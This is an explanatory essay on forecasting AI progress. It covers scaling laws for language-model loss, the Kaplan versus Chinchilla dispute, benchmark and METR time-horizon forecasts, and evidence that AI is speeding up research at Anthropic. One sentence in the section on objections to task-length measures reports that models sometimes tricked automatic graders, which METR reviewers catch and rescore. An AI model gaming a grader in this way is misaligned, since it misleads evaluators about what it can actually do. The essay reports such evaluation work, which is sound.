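Von Foerster and colleagues had themselves identified the variable that later changed, family size. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that such self-regulation was the paper's real point, and that von Foerster and colleagues never expected the doomsday to happen. They did expect control to be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures they mentioned included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

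A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster that same month with a simpler answer. She had read about the forecast in *Time* magazine and was facing an unplanned pregnancy in middle age. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. MacEachern found the letter in von Foerster's files, along with his reply agreeing with everything she had written.

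## Language-model loss and training compute

Before training a large language model, AI developers train dozens of small ones, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the model they plan to build. Von Foerster and colleagues had no similar way to test their population curve, because the world has only one population history.

Researchers extrapolate a language model's loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17%.

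### The scaling law and its floor

The simplest scaling law relates loss to compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

L(C) = c + a·C^(−b),

where C is compute and a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. The constant c is a floor. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model could not predict every token. The part of the loss above the floor, called the reducible loss, follows a power law.

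A second version separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The A term is the error from having too small a model, and the B term is the error from training it on too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed budget forces a trade-off between N and D. If N grows as C^x, D can grow only as C^(1−x). The best choice makes both terms shrink at the same rate, which requires αx = β(1−x). The reducible loss then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

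Fits to one much-studied set of runs put this combined exponent between about 0.15 and 0.18. If it is 1/6, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, and 10,000 times the compute divides the reducible loss by about 4.6. For a model with a loss of 2.3 and a floor of 1.8, that increase in compute would cut the reducible loss from 0.5 to 0.11 and the total loss by 17%, to 1.91.

On logarithmic axes, the total loss flattens as it approaches the floor, c, rather than following a straight line. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted results from six models in the openly released Pythia family and found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the estimated exponent.

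### What has to stay the same

A scaling law applies to models built and trained like the ones used to fit it. Developers therefore keep the mix of training data and the network's general design the same at every model size. Zhao and Ren warn that changing the data or the optimization method can change the curve itself.

Developers also have to tune each model's training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Poor tuning can hide the scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

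Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A hurried search for good settings therefore tends to understate the performance of small models more than that of large ones, which skews the slope of the fitted line.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means model size and training text should grow equally fast. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 155 times as large, trained on 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's rule multiplies both by 32. Developers had followed Kaplan's rule, so the large models of that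 period were trained on too little text for their size. The formula with separate terms for N and D is now usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model that DeepMind trained using Hoffmann's rule.

Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted parameters. Language models contain a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Kaplan left the table's parameters out of the count and Hoffmann included them. The table makes up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one, so the choice affects the slope mainly for small models.

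Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation by simulation. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, used it to generate results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and then left out the embeddings. The simulated exponent was close to 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues got a similar result, 0.74 without embeddings, by training real networks with only two layers. When they included the embeddings, the best model size and amount of text grew at nearly the same rate. Lourie and colleagues mention other causes, including how long the learning rate took to warm up at the start of training.

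Kaplan's exponent was roughly right for small models under his way of counting, but wrong for the much larger models that developers used it to plan. More precise measurements over the same range would not have revealed the problem.

### Forecasts made before the result

The forecast that extrapolates furthest is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the compute formula, including a floor, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (The report's wording, "at most 10,000x less compute", could also mean at least one ten-thousandth, but its abstract gives an upper limit of one thousandth for all its predictions.) Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data.

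OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows GPT-4's loss on the curve. But it doesn't quantify the error, and it withholds the model's size and compute, so outsiders can't check the result. It also published the forecast only after it had succeeded, and a company whose forecast had missed badly would have had less reason to publish.

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) applied the Chinchilla formula to particle physics, using networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted the formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, predicted the losses of five larger models and then trained them. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and its loss was within 0.22% of the prediction. The worst error, 0.66%, was for the smallest of the five.

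These percentages make the forecasts look more precise than they are, because the loss fell only 3.5% across the five models, from 0.786 to 0.758, while compute rose 24-fold. At that rate, an error of 0.66% in the loss corresponds to about a doubling of compute. The forecast for the largest model was better, with an error corresponding to about 25% in compute.

Uslu and colleagues also could not determine the floor, because any value from zero to about 0.2 fitted their data almost equally well. This uncertainty didn't spoil a forecast at 113 times the compute, but it leaves open how far the loss can eventually fall.

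Marin, an open AI research project, pre-registers some of its forecasts by announcing them before training. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, one such forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter language model, which used 300 times as much compute as the forecast had drawn on. This is the most convincing of the language-model forecasts, because pre-registration rules out choosing which result to report after seeing it.

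Marin also pre-registered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model's actual loss was lower, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

### Where the formulas failed

The Chinchilla formula often does worse over a wide range of compute. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, and compared its predictions with the runs that used more. The formula predicted well up to about 20 times the fitted compute, but its errors grew quickly from 100 times onward. They found the same pattern in Hoffmann's own data.

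Li and Maddison compared it with a formula that imitates the training process step by step, including the random noise from training on small batches of text. Their results, in units of 0.00001 on a standard error measure, show how misleading a good fit can be:

| Formula | Error on fitted runs | Error at up to 1,024 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Noisy quadratic system | 2.8 | 2.5 |

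The Chinchilla formula fitted the known runs more than three times as well and predicted the new ones more than three times as badly.

One weakness of the Chinchilla formula is that it simply adds the effects of model size and text. It therefore implies that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than this. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

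L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. In one set of runs, the added exponent cut the average error on the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. In another, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. For the largest current budgets, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, had the same problem with a much shorter extrapolation. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) held out a model with 1.7 billion parameters, less than twice the size of the next largest. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was 0.0174, compared with 0.0056 for the formula with k (estimated at 0.41). Losses at this scale are around 2, so even the larger error is under 1%. That error is modest, equivalent to about 25%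 in compute, but it appeared just beyond the range of the fitted data.

The two OpenEuroLLM fits would diverge much further at larger scales. The Chinchilla fit has a loss floor of 1.42 and a combined compute exponent of 0.13, while the other has a floor of 1.03 and an exponent of 0.084. Starting from a loss of 2.0, 10,000 times the compute would reduce the loss to 1.59 under the Chinchilla fit and 1.48 under the other. With unlimited compute, the gap would widen to 0.39.

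*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) also tested extrapolation on Hoffmann's data, fitting formulas to 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the loss of larger ones. A power law was off by 1.34% on average, and a surface with squared logarithmic terms by 0.79%.

These failures are easier to reconcile with the successful forecasts than they seem, because OpenAI only had to extrapolate one training recipe as compute grew, while a formula for N and D has to cover every combination. The largest errors that Videau and colleagues found were for models with far too much or too little text for their size. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, since Uslu and colleagues also used the Chinchilla formula, and it worked at 113 times the compute. Nobody seems to have a rule that predicts which extrapolations will succeed.

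Sampling error is another problem. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves were similar near the data but had very different floors. This affected the choice between two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which place a standard rescaling step at different points. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm at sizes nobody had tested, but when the designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

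### Skills with power-law frequencies

There is no agreed explanation for why loss follows a power law, or for the size of the exponents. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review the candidate explanations in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and conclude, "We still do not know."

The most common explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Some facts and patterns appear in text constantly and others very rarely. If a model learns the common ones first, each increase in size adds rarer and less useful ones. A simple version goes as follows:

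1. Predicting text takes many separate skills, such as knowing a fact or a rule of grammar. Rank them from most to least common, and suppose that the nth skill matters for a share P/n^p of all predictions, where P is a constant and p is greater than 1.
2. Whenever the text calls for a skill that the model lacks, the loss on that prediction is higher by a fixed amount.
3. A model with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N. To keep the arithmetic simple, let that number be N, and suppose that training fills the room with the most common skills.
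4. The reducible loss is then proportional to the sum of P/n^p over all the skills ranked below N. An integral gives a good approximation to this sum, P/((p − 1)·N^(p−1)).

The reducible loss therefore falls as a power law in model size, with exponent α = p − 1. Hoffmann estimated α at 0.34, which requires p = 1.34.

The same reasoning applies to the amount of text. Suppose a model must see a skill used some fixed number of times to learn it. With D tokens, it learns the skills whose share of predictions is above some constant divided by D, which are those up to a rank proportional to D^(1/p). Substituting this rank for N gives a loss that falls as D^(−(p−1)/p).

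This makes the explanation testable, because one number, p, determines both exponents. With p = 1.34, the exponent for text should be 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann reported. However, a later refit of the same runs gives 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for text. A model-size exponent of 0.35 implies a text exponent of 0.26, which is clearly too low.

Word frequencies follow a power law (Zipf's law), which makes the starting assumption plausible. But skills are harder to count than words, and nobody has a ranked list of the skills that language requires. The detailed mathematical versions of this theory also mostly describe linear models trained on squared error, which are much simpler than language models.

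### Exponents fixed by the network

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of the network determine the exponents. They divide the reducible loss into three parts, which are inversely proportional to the network's width, its depth, and the cube root of training time, respectively. In their account, the data and the details of the design affect only each part's coefficient.

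The 1/3 exponent comes from the softmax, a step that turns a list of scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so larger differences between scores give more confident predictions. When the right answer is nearly certain, the scores have to become very large. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, derive the consequence:

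1. Suppose the network already ranks the options correctly and only needs larger scores. Let s be their typical size. Where one option is well ahead, the remaining error is tiny. Nearly all the loss comes from close cases, in which the network still divides its probability between the top two options.
2. As the scores grow, fewer cases count as close. In varied data, their share is proportional to 1/s, so the loss is too.
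3. Training increases s at a rate proportional to how steeply the loss falls as s grows. The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s².
4. It follows that s³ grows in proportion to training time t. Therefore s grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If every step uses fresh text and the settings are comparable, this sum is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which gives β = 1/3.

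The width term arises because a network stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. This interference falls in inverse proportion to width. The depth term comes from averaging across layers. If each layer makes a similar small correction with its own independent error, the errors partly cancel, and the remaining error falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

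The number of parameters, N, is about 12 times the depth times the square of the width. The best shape keeps width and depth in proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3). The loss due to limited size therefore falls as N^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to 1/3, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), the same exponent as in the worked example.

Liu and Gore checked the theory on several families of models. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Hoffmann's 0.28 for text and the refitted 0.37 are also near 1/3. Pythia provides weaker evidence on width and depth because its models cover a limited range of sizes. Other fits agree less well with the theory. The OpenEuroLLM fit that predicted the 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurately has a compute exponent of 0.084, half what the theory predicts.

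### Power laws from a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. They built a random graph by connecting 8,192 points with about 50,000 randomly placed links. A random walk moves from point to point along these links and is equally likely to take any link from its current point. Neither the graph nor the walks contain power laws. The researchers trained small two-layer networks to predict the next point in a walk, much as a language model predicts the next token.

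The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with a floor fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times for data. The power law wasn't tested against more similar curves, such as those Clauset and colleagues found hard to rule out. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data.

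It is less clear that the experiment supports fixed exponents. Making some links much more likely than others barely changed the exponents, as Liu and Gore would expect, but a smaller graph with 1,000 points gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. When Barkeshli and colleagues moved from simplified language toward real text, the exponent for model size also fell, from 0.98 when each word depended only on the one before to about 0.5 for text written by a two-layer model and for real text.

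For real text, the exponent also depended on the rules for setting initial weights and learning rates. It was about 0.35, close to 1/3, under the standard rules and about 0.5 under an alternative set. Liu and Gore could reply that these networks were very small, and that the next step in a random walk is too uncertain for their softmax argument to apply. The networks trained on particle jets, whose exponent for data was only 0.06, may also fall outside the theory, because many jets are ambiguous. Each exception is reasonable, but together they make the theory less general than the word "universality" suggests.

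### Telling the explanations apart

Exponents near 1/3 can't settle the question, just as an exponent near 3/4 didn't settle the cause of Kleiber's law. The two accounts differ more clearly on other measurements:

| Observation | If power laws come from skills in the data | If the network fixes the exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same network on text with a different spread of common and rare skills | The exponents change | Only the coefficients change |
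| Track the softmax scores during training | No particular pattern | They grow as the 1/3 power of training time |
| Train longer on the same text | Gains stop once the model has learned every skill the text can teach | Gains continue if the text is varied enough |

Liu and colleagues have already measured some of the softmax scores in Pythia. A language model uses one softmax to produce its final output and many others in its attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use. They found that the scores in some attention heads grew with exponents close to 1/3, but the scores in the final softmax did not. These measurements are better evidence than another fit to the loss because they test a step inside the proposed mechanism. They also changed the theory, which had previously considered only the final softmax.

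The evidence on repeating training data is mixed. The five particle-physics models went through their data about 2.8 times and stayed close to a curve fitted to models that had not completed one pass. For language models, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that repeating a fixed body of text and enlarging the model eventually leads to overfitting, which makes the model worse on new text. They prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times as strong as usual.

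The two accounts could also apply at different stages of training. According to Liu and Gore, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues used the statistics of language to calculate an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for text. This matches early training, when a model's predictions are still vague and the softmax behaves almost linearly. Later the predictions sharpen and the exponent rises toward 1/3. If so, a forecaster who fitted only the early stage would predict too little improvement.

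### Where the trend would end

If the power law comes from the frequencies of skills, it lasts only as long as the frequencies of rarer skills keep falling in the same way. Small models never learn the rare skills, so their losses would not reveal a change in that pattern. There is some reason to expect a change, because in the text that Barkeshli and colleagues used, the frequencies of adjacent token pairs follow a power law whose slope changes partway along.

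If the softmax produces the 1/3 exponent, the trend should last while the scores are large but still far below their target size. In the toy models that Liu and colleagues studied, the softmax stopped slowing the fall in loss once its scores reached that size. Developers can measure these scores during training, so they might be able to tell in advance that the trend will end this way. A redesigned network could also raise or lower the exponent, and a fit to older models would then be useless for predicting its loss.

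In either case the loss can't fall below its floor, and estimates of that floor differ between fits. The supply of text may become a limit sooner. Kim and colleagues point out that compute is growing much faster than the amount of text on the web, while most scaling laws assume fresh text at every scale. With their stronger penalty, when models were trained on a fixed body of text, loss still fell as a power law in the number of parameters, but toward a floor set by that text. A forecast that assumes unlimited fresh text will be too optimistic for a developer who has run out of it.

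## Benchmark scores and task length as forecasts of AI ability

People who use a language model care whether it can answer a question or write a program that runs. Loss is only a proxy for these abilities, so a developer who can forecast a planned model's loss to within 1% still has to work out what the model will be able to do.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI tried to forecast one ability directly. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems that a computer can grade by running tests on each answer. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. Averaged over a group of problems, OpenAI found that smaller models approximately followed

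−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The company fitted this to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it graphed, was very accurate. Most of the other predictions were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI made these predictions in advance and across three orders of magnitude of compute, but only for problems that small models can already solve some of the time, and the main reason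 to build a bigger model is to solve the rest.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Each question describes a bet, its odds and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. A bet with good odds is a good decision even if the person loses. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Perhaps the mid-sized models had learned to judge a bet by its outcome, and GPT-4 had learned to weigh the odds. If so, the earlier scores would not have shown when models would start weighing the odds.

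### How a smooth loss produces a sudden score

Suppose a question has a single correct answer 50 tokens long, with no partial credit. If the model's average loss on those tokens is L, it produces the whole answer with probability e^(−50L). Now let L halve with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
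| 100 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 54% |

The loss fell steadily from model to model, but someone who gave the two smallest models a hundred such questions would probably see zero or one correct answers from each, and might conclude that they lacked the ability altogether. Taking the logarithm of the score shows the steady trend, because −log(score) is 50L. OpenAI's formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate in the same way.

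Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, since a model gets no credit for improving until it rates the right option above all the others. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models can't reliably answer with the letter of an option until they have several billion parameters. If researchers instead compare the model's loss on the text of each option, progress is visible in much smaller models.

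Thresholds can hide a steady improvement for a while, but they can't turn it into a decline like the one on Hindsight Neglect. Lourie and colleagues conclude from earlier work that a careful choice of metric removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in benchmark scores.

### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Bhagia and colleagues first predict a large model's loss on a benchmark and then convert that loss into an accuracy. The method works as follows:

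1. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text.
2. For each benchmark they measured the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to it, so that model size and amount of text predict task loss.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss, L, into accuracy: a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b. The curve is flat near chance for weak models and flattens again near the top for strong ones.
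4. To forecast a large model, they calculated its task loss from the first fit and read off the accuracy from the second.

They tested the method on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger one used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. Its results, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 |
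| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average error was 4.2 percentage points. For MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the forecast was nearly perfect. For the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions, it was too low by 10 and 11 points, because the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy at a given loss. These misses were hard to foresee from the fits to the small models, where the average error was at most 1.2% for task loss and 2.6% for accuracy on every benchmark.

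Bhagia and colleagues also dropped two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the small models' scores on them didn't rise consistently with scale. That is sensible when forecasting, but it means the average error covers only tasks that already looked predictable.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting accuracy in two steps compounds the errors, so they predict it directly from compute. Their formula has the same shape as OpenAI's, with −log(accuracy) falling as a power of compute after a correction for guessing. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2 points, ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. This looks better than 4.2 points, but the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. A curve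 with a bend had a slightly larger average error but did better on half the benchmarks, so the data don't clearly favour either shape.

An earlier study by Nicholas Lourie and others (2025) found that as few as 39% of tasks scale predictably. It lists tasks on which ability appears suddenly, declines with scale, or declines and then recovers. This figure is compatible with the successful forecasts, but it suggests that they came from the more predictable tasks.

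Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on small models suggests that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. They checked this on a few benchmarks with two network designs, and all the points fell on one trend. A developer who only wants to know which design is better can therefore compare losses, without knowing which abilities a lower loss will bring.

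Loss stops being a good proxy for capability when the training data change, because a developer could then lower the loss without making the model more capable.

### METR's time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are also limited for long forecasts because their scores stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no upper limit, called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks in minutes.

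METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its chance of success, which can be written as

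p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the horizon.

The average hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

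In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase of a little over three orders of magnitude. METR added that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based this estimate on only six models.

### How the 2025 forecast fared

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, the two rates imply the following horizons, in hours, for models released later:

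| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 | 3.9 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 | 6.0 | about 12 |

Within a year, the headline trend's forecast was too low by a factor of more than four. The faster rate predicted much better, although there had been little evidence for it. A small error in estimating the slope from six years of data should matter little one year later, so the rate itself had probably changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted data outside the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's, and a pair of independent linear trends predicted those three best. Reasoning models, which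 work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven the speed-up.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that January, the doubling time over the whole period was 196 days. For models since 2023 it was 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old ones. Changing the test thus moved the recent trend by about a fifth.

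In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end was twice what the seven-month trend implied.

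By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

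### Objections to measuring ability by task length

METR's original tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade, and most jobs aren't like that. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a professional's full day of work. The people it times are also new to each problem, and someone who knew the project would be quicker. METR did find similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

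Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with internal measurements from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's reply can account for a constant gap, since office work may be harder for AI than tidy software tasks. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, and the reply does not explain a difference in growth as easily. The evidence is limited, because it covers four months at one company and the extrapolated horizons were reconstructed from scores on other benchmarks. This is still the most serious of the objections because it concerns the slope of the trend.

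The shortage of long tasks mostly affects the level of the trend rather than its slope. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons equally does not change the slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would shift the date of any milestone by about five months. The slope could still be biased if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler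 had no data to test this.

It's also unclear whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through most of that 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so they probably grew faster in those years than the models' abilities did. This can't explain the speed-up of 2025 and 2026, because the horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

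Developers also train models toward the kind of task METR tests. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. Epoch AI finds that recent gains are concentrated in easily checked work that companies target. Developers now optimize more for tasks like METR's, which are a proxy for the actual goal of ability at work in general.

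METR has partly answered this objection. Its reviewers look for runs in which a model tricked the grader, and change the score. It has also reported that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The judgment tasks added in November test the objection more directly, and the models' weak results on them suggest that it is at least partly right.

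### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, and both released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

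The published measurement comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on that index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold with other companies' models included.

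METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend but not much of the reasoning behind the conclusion. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, like those in METR's original task suite.

### What drives the trend

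Growing investment in compute is the most obvious cause. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. This spending doesn't appear on the chart, just as research budgets don't appear on charts of Moore's law.

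Todd also lists an unusually large rise in training compute as a possible cause of the 2026 jump. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

Reinforcement learning may also explain the speed-up, which would then be temporary. While it used a small share of the training budget, developers could increase it much faster than the budget grew. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

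The third candidate is AI-assisted research. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need for AI to double the pace of progress:

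1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to make up the whole difference. They must improve 2.5 times as fast as before if compute used to supply a third of the progress, and 3 times as fast if it supplied half.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows as the square root of labour, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
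3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold gain, which is close. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

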